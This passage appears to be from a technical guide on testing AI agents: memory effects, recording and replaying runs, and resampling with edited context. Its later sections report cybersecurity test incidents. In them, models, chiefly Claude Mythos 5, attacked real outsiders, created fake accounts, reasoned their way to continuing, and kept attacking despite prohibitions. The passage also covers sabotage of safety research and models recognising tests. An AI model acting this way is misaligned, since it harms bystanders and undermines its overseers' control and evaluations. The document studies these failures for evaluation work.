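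The second design supports an in-use claim if the histories are a random sample of those the agent has in service. The easiest method is to copy the notes of 100 randomly chosen customers. But the old version wrote those notes, and a new version may write different ones. To test the new version's memory, the shop has to feed it those customers' past requests in order, with the database and clock as they were at the time, and let it write its own notes. Copied notes are still the right test for the first day after an update, when the new version starts with the old version's notes.

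In the third design, testers need to separate the effect of memory from changes in the work itself. Al-Tawaha and colleagues showed this with an email agent that worked through one mailbox from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The agent's total of unsafe replies rose steadily, but so did the total for an agent without memory, because there were more emails and their topics became more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

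The team therefore used a fixed set of 40 test requests. They built the memory from the first 200 messages or other interactions, ran the 40 requests without saving anything to memory, and repeated the test after every 200 further interactions. A reply counted against the memory only if a judge found it unsafe, the agent without memory had answered the same request safely, and the unsafe content came from the stored records. In simulated medical and university offices, the rate of such replies typically rose as the memory grew. It reached 30% to 50% for systems that searched their whole history and mostly stayed at 10% to 20% for one that kept only recent material. Putting the interactions in random order changed the size of the effect for some systems but did not remove the upward trend.

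The levels are higher than an office should expect, because the team had picked requests that caused trouble in a pilot run. An LLM judged the replies and agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time. In a second experiment, which needed no judge, the team placed unique fake passwords in the files of tool-using agents and checked whether those passwords appeared in anything the agents wrote. Over 20 tasks, leaks became more common with a longer memory in all seven combinations of model and platform.

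A test with a short history can favour the system that does worse over a longer one. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) simulated nine weeks of chat and email for six invented users. After three weeks, a memory with a fixed size limit answered 81.2% of questions correctly, and one that stored facts as a network with no size limit answered 75.9%. By week nine, the fixed-size memory had fallen to 78.4% because it had deleted old material to make room, while the network had risen to 90.4%.

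### Counting histories instead of runs

The usual formulas for estimating a failure rate assume that runs are independent and equally likely to fail. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, uses this assumption to separate two kinds of flaky test. Ordinary statistics apply to tests whose results vary only by chance, but not to tests where something in the program or its environment changes between runs. For example, typing "1+1" twice into a calculator without clearing it produces "1+11+1".

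Carrying memory from one run to the next violates both parts of the assumption. Suppose testers send the refund agent a series of requests from one customer, and each run has a 5% chance of leaving a note that reads like a standing approval. The first run starts without such a note and has a 0.1% chance of an overpayment. By the 21st run, the chance that such a note exists is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the chance of an overpayment has risen to 5.2%. The measured overpayment rate therefore depends on how many runs the testers do, averaging 2.9% over 20 runs and 7.2% over 200.

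The results also depend on each other. If the agent overpays in run 21, it almost certainly has a stale approval, so its chance of overpaying in run 22 is about 8%, compared with 5.3% if the testers knew nothing about run 21.

Böhme suggests checking whether results are independent with the turning point test, which counts how often a series of measurements changes direction. A series of n independent values should have about 2(n − 2)/3 peaks and troughs, or 32 for 50 runs. The test suits a measurement such as the length of each run better than a string of passes and failures, which has too many ties. It is poor at detecting a slow trend, which a growing memory is likely to cause, so comparing the early runs with the late ones is a better check for that.

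Böhme's remedy is to run each test from exactly the same state. That makes the runs independent but limits the claim to one memory. For a claim about all customers, testers have to sample histories, and the number of histories then matters more than the number of runs. Suppose 5% of histories contain a stale approval and the shop draws 20 of them at random. Even if it makes so many runs from each that it measures every history's failure rate exactly, the overall result depends on how many stale approvals happen to be in the sample:

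| Histories with a stale approval | Chance | Measured overpayment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 38% | 0.50% |
| 2 | 19% | 0.89% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 1.29% or more |

The true rate is 0.495%, but about one sample of 20 histories in every 13 would put the agent over the 1% limit, and more than a third would miss the problem because they contain no stale approval. More runs from the same 20 histories would not fix this. With 100 histories, the chance of drawing no stale approval falls to 0.6%, even if the shop makes only ten runs from each. Ten runs from one history still give the shop more information than one run does, but how much more depends on how closely their results are correlated.

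Each percentage in Spencer's experiment is based on 324 answers, but these came from the histories of only six users, with 18 questions per user and three repetitions. To test whether the ranking changed between weeks three and nine, Spencer counted each user once. The change went in the same direction for five users and was zero for the sixth, which gives a p-value of 0.063. The lowest possible p-value with six users is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.031, which requires all six to change in the same direction. The test reached that value when a second LLM judge graded the same answers.

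How the agent stores its notes determines what counts as one history. If it reads only the notes on the customer it is serving, each customer has a separate history, and the shop has thousands to sample. If it searches one collection of notes on everybody, the live agent has a single history, and one misleading note can affect every customer. Testers can create alternative histories by giving separate copies of the agent different random samples of past requests. Before launch, the shop can use the copies' average failure rate to estimate the live agent's. But the live agent will have only one memory, which may be as bad as the worst copy's, so the shop should also check how much the failure rate varies between copies.

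## Recording a run and replaying it

Suppose the refund agent pays a customer $120 without approval, and the shop wants to know why. Engineers can restore the database, clock and notes from that day, but the hosted model still draws fresh random numbers. If the agent overpays in 8% of runs from that state, they need 12 or 13 runs on average to see another overpayment, and it may happen differently. A recording lets them return to the original payment as often as they like. In a replay, the agent's code runs again, and a replay system answers some or all of the code's calls from the recording.

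### What to record

Runs diverge at boundaries, the points where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or makes a routing decision, such as passing a customer to another agent. The code between boundaries normally does the same thing whenever it gets the same replies. A recorder therefore saves what goes in and out at each boundary:

1. It intercepts the call and saves the request and its settings.
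2. It notes the time and passes the call on unchanged.
3. It saves the reply or the error, the time, and the model version named in the reply.
4. It gives the call a position in the run and a name with a count, so the second model call becomes model[2].
5. It removes passwords and other secrets, then writes the entry to disk.
6. It returns the original reply to the agent.

Two entries from the faulty run might look like this:

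| Field | Model call | Payment call |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 3 | 4 |
| Name and count | model[2] | pay_refund[1] |
| Input | Full prompt, including a stale approval | Order 1042, $120 |
| Output | Call pay_refund for $120 | Paid, refund 501 |
| Version | Model name in the reply | Version of the tool's code |
| Settings | Temperature, as sent | Timeout of 5 seconds |
| Error | None | None |
| Time | 14:02:05 to 14:02:07 | 14:02:07 to 14:02:08 |

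Recorders can intercept calls in the agent's code or on the network. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) takes the first approach and has developers mark each boundary with one line of code. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, a tool that places a proxy between the agent and the internet and saves all web traffic. The proxy is outside the agent, so agrepl works with any programming language and needs no changes to the agent, but it can't record a tool reading a local file.

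One call in the agent's code can produce several network requests, because many client libraries retry after an error. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder that now groups these attempts under one call. In recordings from its older versions, the count of model calls is doubled. The shop should still record every attempt, because a payment that timed out and then succeeded on retry may have gone through twice.

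A set of incomplete records can look consistent. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) deleted either the first tool call or every tool call from the records of 48 runs. Repeated runs of the same case still agreed completely. A check for required tool names caught only half of the damaged records, because the tools were optional in the other cases. Comparing each record with a separate log, written as each tool finished, caught them all. The shop can similarly compare the recorded payments with the payment company's statement.

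### Full replay, cut-point replay and live rerun

After the overpayment, the shop's engineers change the payment tool so that it refuses any payment over $100 without an approval number. They want to know whether this would have stopped the faulty payment. The run had five boundaries, and the engineers can answer each one from the record or execute it live:

| Boundary | Recorded result | Full replay | Cut-point replay | Live rerun |
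|---|---|---|---|---|
| model[1] | Call look_up_order | Record | Record | Live |
| look_up_order[1] | Price $120 | Record | Record | Live |
| model[2] | Call pay_refund for $120 | Record | Record | Live |
| pay_refund[1] | Paid | Record | Live, repaired tool | Live, repaired tool |
| model[3] | "Your refund is on its way" | Record | Live | Live |

Full replay takes the result at every boundary from the record. It makes no model calls, so it is fast and costs almost nothing. Engineers can step through the faulty run and see that the prompt for model[2] contained a stale approval. They can also use full replay to test the code between boundaries. For example, if they rewrite the parser that reads the model's replies, they can replay a thousand old runs and check that the new parser extracts the same actions.

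Full replay can't test the repair, because it returns the recorded result "Paid" without running the payment tool. A test that forbids large payments without approval would therefore fail both before and after the repair.

Cut-point replay takes the first three results from the record, then runs the repaired tool on the recorded request, using a test database. The tool rejects the payment. The same test fails with the old tool, so the engineers know that the repair changed the outcome. The last model call must also run live, because the recorded reply would tell the customer that a refund is on its way.

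A live rerun executes everything again and shows what the whole agent does now. A single one is a poor test of the repair, because the agent would avoid the overpayment in 92% of runs even with the old tool. Live reruns become informative when testers do many of them.

Like any reproduced run, a perfect replay proves what happened once, but not how often it happens. The cut-point test has the same limit. It shows that the tool now refuses this payment. After the refusal, the model might ask for approval or might pay $60 twice, and one live reply is only a single sample of what it does.

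### Calls that are not in the record

If the live model asks for approval, the replay system has no recorded answer to return, because the original run contains no approval request. It can stop, make the call live or simulate a reply.

Stopping the replay when a request doesn't match the record is the safest default. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents SymTrace, a replay system for groups of cooperating agents. SymTrace checks the position and content of each request and stops at the first mismatch, without searching ahead for a record that fits. NovaFabric also stops by default, and reports an error if a recorded reply is left unused. Testers should count a stopped replay as inconclusive, since the new call may be correct. *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026), a tool for auditing agents that retrieve documents, similarly accepts a replay only if the record covers everything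 the changed decision depends on.

Live calls let the run continue, but they can have real effects. NovaFabric lets operators separately permit calls that only read data, calls that change data and calls that affect outside systems. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, which has two modes. The permissive mode makes a fresh model call whenever a request doesn't match the record, and logs the result as part of a new run. The strict mode compares the new run with the old one event by event and reports the first difference.

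A simulated supervisor could answer the approval request without bothering a real one, but the simulated services must also be in the right state. Luan and colleagues point out that returning a recorded "success" doesn't repeat the original change to an outside system. If engineers return the recorded response to a payment and then let the agent continue live, it may pay again, as it might with a cached order lookup. To prevent this, they must first either apply the recorded changes to the test database or restore a snapshot from that point in the run.

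Unmatched calls are likely to be common once the model runs live. In July 2026, Khatchadourian ran 100 invented financial cases three times each with GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. For each case, he measured the share of runs that followed the most common path:

| Compared | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tool names in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
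| Tool names, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

The lowest possible score with three runs is 33.3%, when all three differ, so the bottom row shows very little agreement. These figures exclude the roughly 5% of runs that came from cases with an invalid record.

A replay system could stop less often if it accepted approximate matches, a feature on agrepl's roadmap, but this is risky. In one of Khatchadourian's cases, Sonnet searched a list of past repairs with two slightly different phrases. One search returned nothing, and the other returned an entry summarising 50 earlier cases. An approximate match could have supplied one search's result for the other. It could also treat a $100 refund and a $120 refund as the same request.

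Matching calls by name and count alone is also too loose. Chronicle gives the second model call the second recorded model reply, and raises an error if a recorded call happens more or fewer times than before. If a code change made the agent pay before requesting approval, each call would still happen once, and the check would pass. Chawla and Koul acknowledge this gap and suggest adding a check on the order of calls.

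### What recordings leave out

Hidden inputs are values that the code reads without crossing a recorded boundary. Suppose the scaffold calculates how many days ago the grinder arrived and puts the number in the prompt. If the original run took place on day 30 and engineers replay it two weeks later without setting the clock back, the number will be 44, which is outside the return window. A system that matches only by name and count would still supply the old reply, so the replay would pass even though the model never saw the new prompt. Comparing the whole request would reveal the difference and stop the replay.

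ActiveGraph requires the code between boundaries to take dates and random values from the log. It doesn't enforce this rule while the agent runs, but strict replay exposes violations. Code that reads the real clock gives a different result on replay, and the replay reports the first event that differs.

The refund agent might look up the customer's order and the courier's delivery record in parallel, and either reply can arrive first. SymTrace saves the sequence in which events occurred and, separately, which events depended on which. *AgentReplay* (2026), a system for measuring the speed of model servers, takes these dependencies from the program that runs the agent instead of inferring them from timestamps. Such inferences can be wrong because one call may start after another has finished without using its result. Chronicle doesn't support parallel tool calls yet.

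Many model services stream their replies, sending the text in pieces as the model generates it. Chronicle stores only the assembled reply, so it can't reproduce a fault that occurs when the connection drops partway through. It also can't yet repeat a recorded error during replay, which matters for payments that time out. Recording can also change the agent's behaviour. An earlier version of NovaFabric read each streamed reply to the end to measure its size, so the agent received nothing until the model had finished.

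Recordings often contain passwords and personal data. NovaFabric stores prompts and replies by default and removes secrets that match known patterns, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili says it misses data including passwords, several types of access key and most personal data. Removing more data can make replay impossible. For some tools, NovaFabric's standard setting keeps only a hash of the result, which can show that a result has changed but can't be returned to the agent during replay. The shop could replace each customer's email address with a consistent placeholder in both the recorded and the new requests, so that they still match.

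### How well Chronicle catches faults

Chawla and Koul tested cut-point replay on six small agents, each with a model call, a tool call and a second model call. They wrote the agents themselves and gave each tool a missing safety check:

| Task | Unsafe result | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | Amount based on the order number | Fixed maximum |
| Invoice | Wrong currency | Currency check |
| Trade | Dollar amount treated as a number of shares | Limit on the trade's value |
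| Email | Too many recipients | List of allowed recipients |
| Payout | Substituted bank account | Account check |
| Deletion | File removed from a live system | Check before deleting |

In the trade example, a request for about $1,000 led the faulty tool to sell 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. The cut-point test replayed the first model call from the record, then ran the tool and the second model call live. In all six cases, it failed with the faulty tool and passed with the repaired one. It also passed after 30 harmless changes of wording. A comparison test that replayed every boundary from the record failed every version, including the repaired ones, because the tool's code never ran.

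The researchers then introduced small faults into the repaired tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". This technique, called mutation testing, measures how many faults a test detects. Cut-point replay caught 51 of the 192 altered versions, and the comparison test caught none.

Cut-point replay missed 141 versions. In 110 of them, the fault had no effect on the recorded request, so no test based on these recordings could have found it. The other 31 changed only details that the test was designed to ignore, such as a status label. Of the 82 faults that changed behaviour on the recorded request, cut-point replay caught 51, or 62%. None of the faults it missed allowed the original unsafe action.

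One recording tests little, as the refund limit shows. If an engineer accidentally made the tool refuse payments of $100 or more instead of those above $100, the tool would still refuse the recorded $120 payment. The shop would need a second test with a payment of exactly $100 to notice the mistake.

Full replay gave identical results in 20 repetitions of every run, but a program that always gives the same answer simulated the model calls, so the experiment doesn't show reproduction with a live model. Chawla and Koul did use a real model, Qwen3.5 4B, to measure the overhead of recording, and found no detectable slowdown. The six agents had no loops or retries, and the same people wrote the faults, the repairs and the tests. The results are good evidence that cut-point replay can test a repair that full replay can't, but they don't show how many faults cut-point replay would catch in a real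 company's agent.

### How other replay systems compare

Mudasiru tested agrepl with 250 replays of five workloads. Every replay matched its recording, and the typical step took 98.3% less time than the original. Both results are to be expected from a system that looks up saved replies with the network switched off.

Khatchadourian uses "replay" to mean rerunning the live model with simulated tools and then comparing the records. His original study covers 2,957 runs in 12 combinations of model and task. Sonnet's decisions repeated more often than its tool calls, but some results in this study show the opposite. With GPT-OSS 20B, three compliance cases had the same sequence of tool names every time but different decisions. The old logs often lack the inputs and results of tool calls, which makes it impossible to replay those runs from the record.

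Luan and colleagues used SymTrace on 536 failed runs by three multi-agent frameworks, all on web tasks. Human annotators had marked the step where each run went wrong. SymTrace returned the recorded response to every call before that step, then let the agents continue live with the temperature at zero. An LLM judge found that the same failure happened again in 80.8% of replays, compared with 68.0% of complete reruns.

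The recorded part matched exactly every time, so the misses came from the live part or from the judge's errors. In one case, Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the replayed one because it had received too many requests. In 71% of the cases, the record covered only two or three steps, and the advantage over a complete rerun was about 10 percentage points. The advantage rose to 26 points when the record covered at least nine steps.

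SymTrace also shows that a live rerun can be a misleading test of a repair. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. When they reran the 536 failed cases, again without changes, 6.9% succeeded within three attempts. A team that edits a prompt and then sees one failed task succeed therefore can't tell whether the edit helped. Replaying up to a suspicious step and adding a targeted instruction there fixed 20% of the failed cases in a single attempt.

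| System | What it records | How it runs the agent again | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronicle | Inputs, outputs, versions and settings at marked boundaries | All from the record, or part live | Tests separated faulty from repaired tools in 6 of 6 cases |
| agrepl | Web requests and replies | All from the record, offline | All 250 replays matched |
| Financial harness | Decisions and tool calls | Live model, simulated tools | Decisions repeated more often than full paths |
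| SymTrace | Model and tool calls, their order and dependencies | From the record up to the failure, then live | Same failure in 80.8% of replays |

### Running the recorded commands again

Engineers can check a recording of a coding agent's run by carrying out its actions again. Under a strict standard, a trajectory is reproducible if applying the recorded edits to the original files produces exactly the files the agent finally saved, and running the recorded commands again gives byte-for-byte identical output. A trajectory that meets both criteria is strong evidence that the recorded actions produced the result. The shop could check its refund agent the same way, by applying the recorded payments and notes to Monday's snapshot and comparing the outcome with the exported final state.

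Identical output is a strict requirement, because a command that prints the time will fail it. In *Knowledge as Code*, Monperrus (2026) reran 400 commands from his coding agents' sessions over the previous eight months. He used his laptop as it was at the time of the test, without network access or permission to change files. Only 219 ran to completion, and 61 of those gave the same output after he masked dates, process numbers and similar details.

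A command's output can change without changing the answer. An LLM judge found that another 110 commands couldn't answer the original question in the test environment, for example because a password was missing. In 78 of the remaining 109 informative cases, the original answer still held. The sample comes from one developer and excludes commands that need the network, whose results probably change more often.

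Restoring the environment helps a great deal in replaying a run. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, reran recorded commands in fresh containers built from the original images. They used 26 rules, fixed in advance, to mask details such as times and temporary file names, most of which change on every run. In 70 of 94 trajectories, every masked output matched the recording. They dropped the other 24, which printed values that vary from run to run.

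Shi and colleagues would have kept some of those 24, because they score how closely each result matches instead of requiring equality. The shop can compare results without an LLM's judgement by masking the refund number and the time of payment, which should differ, and requiring an exact match on the order and the amount.

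## Resuming a recorded run with changed context

The recording of the faulty run shows that a stale approval was in the refund agent's prompt just before it paid $120. It doesn't show that the approval caused the payment, because the agent occasionally overpays with clean notes too. To find out, engineers can resample. They return the run to the point just before the payment, change one piece of context, let the live model continue many times, and compare the results with those from an unchanged copy. Cut-point replay tested a repaired tool on one recorded request, whereas resampling measures how often the model chooses each action. The shop could do it in four steps:

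1. Restore the database, notes and conversation to their state just before model[2], the call that chose the payment.
2. Prepare two versions of the prompt. The control keeps the stale approval. The other has a note of similar length about delivery preferences in its place.
3. Continue each version 200 times with fresh random draws, using a test payment service.
4. Compare the shares of continuations that overpay.

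Suppose the agent overpays in 72 of the 200 control continuations (36%) and in 8 of the 200 with the neutral note (4%). From that point in the run, the approval raises the overpayment rate by 32 percentage points.

The control rate of 36% is much higher than the 8% that testers measured from the start of the task, but both can be right. The recording fixes what the model wrote in its first reply. Suppose that reply calls the customer "pre-approved" in 20% of runs, and that the agent then overpays in 36% of those runs and 1% of the others:

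0.2 × 36% + 0.8 × 1% = 8%

The faulty run happened to be one of the 20%. Resampling from a late point can therefore explain an action, but it doesn't estimate how often the action happens in service. It can also understate a cause, because the word "pre-approved" stays in the prompt after engineers remove the note that led to it. To measure the note's whole effect, they have to replace it before the first model call.

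### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, used resampling to investigate misconduct by agents in its own tests. In July 2026 it gave several models a cybersecurity challenge that required agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off.

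In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the project of a real developer who had nothing to do with the test, and created fake accounts to push for it to be accepted. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were simulated. The transcript alone can't show whether the model attacked because of that belief or would have attacked anyway.

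### Editing what the model knew

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by changing the compacted summary of the agent's earlier work. They generated a summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code. The original described real people as "personas", so they first made that wording neutral. They then added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the developer was a real person outside the test, or that the agent was on the real internet.

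They ran 25 continuations for each even number of edits from 0 to 16, or 225 per model. They chose the edits at random, allowing only combinations without contradictions. Each continuation lasted up to 50 turns. Another LLM invented the tool results, using information from the original transcripts, so nothing reached the internet. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

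With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But its behaviour did not change, and even with all 16 edits it continued the attack in every sample. The researchers then added a section to the summary explicitly telling it not to attack, and it still continued in 3 of 25 samples.

The extra facts changed the model's answers but not its actions, while the explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks. A false belief that the developer was simulated is therefore not enough to explain the behaviour. The difference between 25 out of 25 and 3 out of 25 is too large to be chance, although samples this small leave the exact rates uncertain. The runs counted as "continued" include some in which the model only attempted or prepared a harmful action. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such prohibitions normally appear in the system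 prompt or the user's message, and a model might obey them more reliably there.

The version with no edits was already neutralised, so it isn't an unchanged control and can't show how much the word "persona" contributed to the original attack. The results are averages over random selections of edits, so they show the effect of the number of edits but not which edits mattered. The shop could record which edits each continuation contained and compare the continuations with and without each one.

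Järviniemi and colleagues ran the same 225 continuations on each of ten models, and the models continued the attack in 42% of them. In their main comparison of seven models, six often attacked in situations where they answered that doing so would harm a real person. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

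They also looked for invalid arguments in the models' answers. Mythos 5 often cited a settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the developer was simulated, though many human developers have such files. All the invalid arguments they found supported that conclusion, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model. The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches conclusions that let it carry on with its task.

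### The same evidence inside and outside the session

Anthropic had already used resampling on other incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which covers tests where a configuration error connected models to the real internet, although their prompts said they had no access. In one test, Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry.

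Anthropic showed each tool output from that session, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the session, the model's reasoning had clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet for only three of its actions (1%). It described 72% as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the other 27%.

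The comparison is imperfect because the copies had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. But of the outputs on which the original model took a position, it called fewer than 2% real, so the difference in questioning can't account for the result. Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, and the session's context changed how it interpreted that evidence.

Anthropic then edited the session at the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the software. Adding evidence that the system was real raised the share of continuations in which the model said it was or might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the permitted environment stayed at about 45%. AISI later found the same pattern in a different incident, editing tool results instead of a summary.

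It worked better to state unambiguously in a tool result that the host was live on the public internet. The model then never published the software by the original route, and in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead.

### What made the agents stop

An instruction's position can matter as much as its content. Anthropic inserted a user message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, then varied how many of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the action:

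| Turns between reminder and action | Continuations in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. Both October investigations showed a similar pattern. According to XenoSpectrum's news account of them, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), recognising harm early reduced attacks, but models almost never stopped an attack once they had begun it. The shop should therefore test the $100 limit late in long conversations as well as in the first few turns.

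Resampling can also show that a reassuring run was lucky. In another incident, an internal Anthropic research model had been attacking outsiders' systems when it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. When Anthropic resampled from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations, so anyone reading only the original transcript could overestimate how reliably the model stops when it sees a real target.

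| Change | Continuations in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company made to look fictitious | 0% |
| Neutral sentence placed in the model's reasoning | 14% |
| Sentence saying that the environment was real | 100% |
| Sentence saying that the environment was simulated | 0% |

An unchanged control may not be enough. Adding the neutral sentence to the model's reasoning raised the rate from 5.5% to 14%, even though the sentence had nothing to do with whether the company was real, so the 100% figure is best compared with 14%.

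If a model has a 5.5% chance of stopping, its chance of stopping during a long run depends on how correlated its decisions are. If it had an independent 5.5% chance every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

The model did stop when Anthropic changed the instructions to let it end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. It gave up in every continuation within four turns of discovering that its assigned target had gone offline. When Anthropic started the continuations later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of them. The equivalent for the refund agent would be a tool that hands a difficult case to a human.

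### Starting from partly completed misconduct

Testers can write the beginning of a bad run themselves instead of waiting for an agent to misbehave. UK AISI did this in its "sabotage continuation evaluation". It gave models a history of reasoning and actions that began an attempt to sabotage AI safety research, and observed whether they continued it. It also ran an unprompted version, in which models had opportunities for sabotage but none was already under way.

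The tests covered four Claude models. Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*, an unofficial summary, gives these rates:

| Model | Unprompted sabotage | Continued sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 0% | 7% |
| Opus 4.7 (pre-release), Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0–4% |

The 7% is a conditional rate, like the 36% in the refund example. The chance that a model completes sabotage in service is the chance that it starts multiplied by the chance that it then continues. If a model started sabotage in one task in 1,000 and continued 7% of the time, it would complete sabotage in 0.007% of tasks.

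That calculation assumes that a model treats text written by the testers the way it treats its own. A model that started the sabotage itself may be more likely to finish it than one given an opening that someone else wrote. The second model may also detect that it didn't write the text, which Clauday calls "prefill awareness", and stop for that reason. Continuation tests are still useful for rare misconduct, because testers might need thousands of ordinary runs to see it begin once.

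### Artificial edits and simulated tools

An edit can change behaviour just because it looks odd. With the explicit prohibition, the summary both described an attack in progress and forbade it, and in one sample Mythos 5's reasoning discussed the contradiction. Edits look less odd in a summary than in most other places, because summaries normally contain facts from earlier work. Testers can check whether oddness caused a change by making irrelevant edits of the same length and style, and by wording each real edit in several ways.

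Simulated tools can push a measured rate up or down. Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 invented cybersecurity scenarios, each starting from a summary of failed attempts by permitted means. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack on an outsider, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles. Their measured rates therefore depend partly on how many obstacles the simulator generated. The shop can avoid this by continuing its runs against a restored database and the payment company's test service instead of LLM simulations of them.

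Anthropic warns that the recorded history is another source of error, because misbehaviour in a resampled run may partly reflect the harmful behaviour already in the transcript. It also relies on LLM graders that it couldn't fully check, so it trusts differences between conditions more than absolute rates. AISI faces a similar issue because it tested Opus 5 while also using it to simulate the environment and classify the results.

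Answers to direct questions also depend on context. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might cause real harm, it acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time. When it was promised that its answer was a private note that no operator would read, it did so 27% of the time. Testers should therefore use several questions and give more weight to the model's actions than to its answers.

### When the model notices the test

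A model that infers that its environment is simulated may do things it wouldn't do to real people, so the test would overestimate misconduct in deployment. If it infers that its conduct is being tested, it may instead behave better than usual, which would lead to an underestimate.

AISI looked for both in the models' written reasoning. The table gives its results for the 100 scenarios, with the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

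| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Under 10% |

Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from the main analysis of edited summaries because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the conclusions. Those experiments depend on the model treating each edit as information about its situation. If it thinks the whole environment is fake, it may take a statement that the developer is real as part of the fiction, and a continued attack is then weak evidence of how the model treats real people.

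The researchers kept GPT-6 Astra in the 100 scenarios, with a warning. Its attacks went beyond its instructions even if everything was simulated, so they still count as failures to follow the task's limits, but they are weaker evidence about what the model would do on the real internet.

Opus 4.8's figure may be too low for a different reason. It reached its text-length limit before the test ended in 153 of its 200 runs.

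### Why newer models did better

Anthropic's newer models attempted far fewer attacks than Mythos 5. Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model respects its limits, in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, it identified that purpose 45% of the time. The newer models were much more likely to do both, so AISI can't say with confidence whether they have become better behaved or better at recognising tests.

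A short calculation shows how much awareness could explain. Let a be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, and suppose it never attacks in those runs. Then

attack rate without suspicion = measured rate / (1 − a)

For Mythos 5.1, the measured rate is 0.3%. If it suspected a test in 90% of runs, its rate in the other 10% would be 3%. For awareness to explain the whole fall from Mythos 5's 60%, it would have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs. Some real improvement is therefore likely, unless the model nearly always suspects a test. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down, so the share of runs in which its reasoning mentions one may be too low. The runs in which it suspected nothing may also differ in other ways, such as offering fewer opportunities to attack.

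A measured rate of zero is also less reassuring when the model often suspects a test. If Opus 5.5 had suspected a test in 90% of its 300 runs, only the other 30 would show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Zero attacks in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 10%.

Anthropic puts more weight on training. In its September assessment, it attributed a decline in biased reasoning across its production models to changes in training, and reported that adding more alignment exercises reduced such reasoning on a separate test. AISI couldn't collect this kind of direct evidence because it has no access to the training process, but the evidence concerns biased reasoning, not attacks. In October, according to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic again suggested that better training may have contributed to the newer models' results, while AISI said it couldn't rule out awareness of the test, and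 these explanations could both be true.

They also differ on where the biased reasoning came from. AISI suspects that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, but says its evidence is indirect. Anthropic found examples of such reasoning in its training records but saw no increase during training. It takes this as a sign that its exercises don't directly encourage the reasoning, and it didn't find a single root cause.

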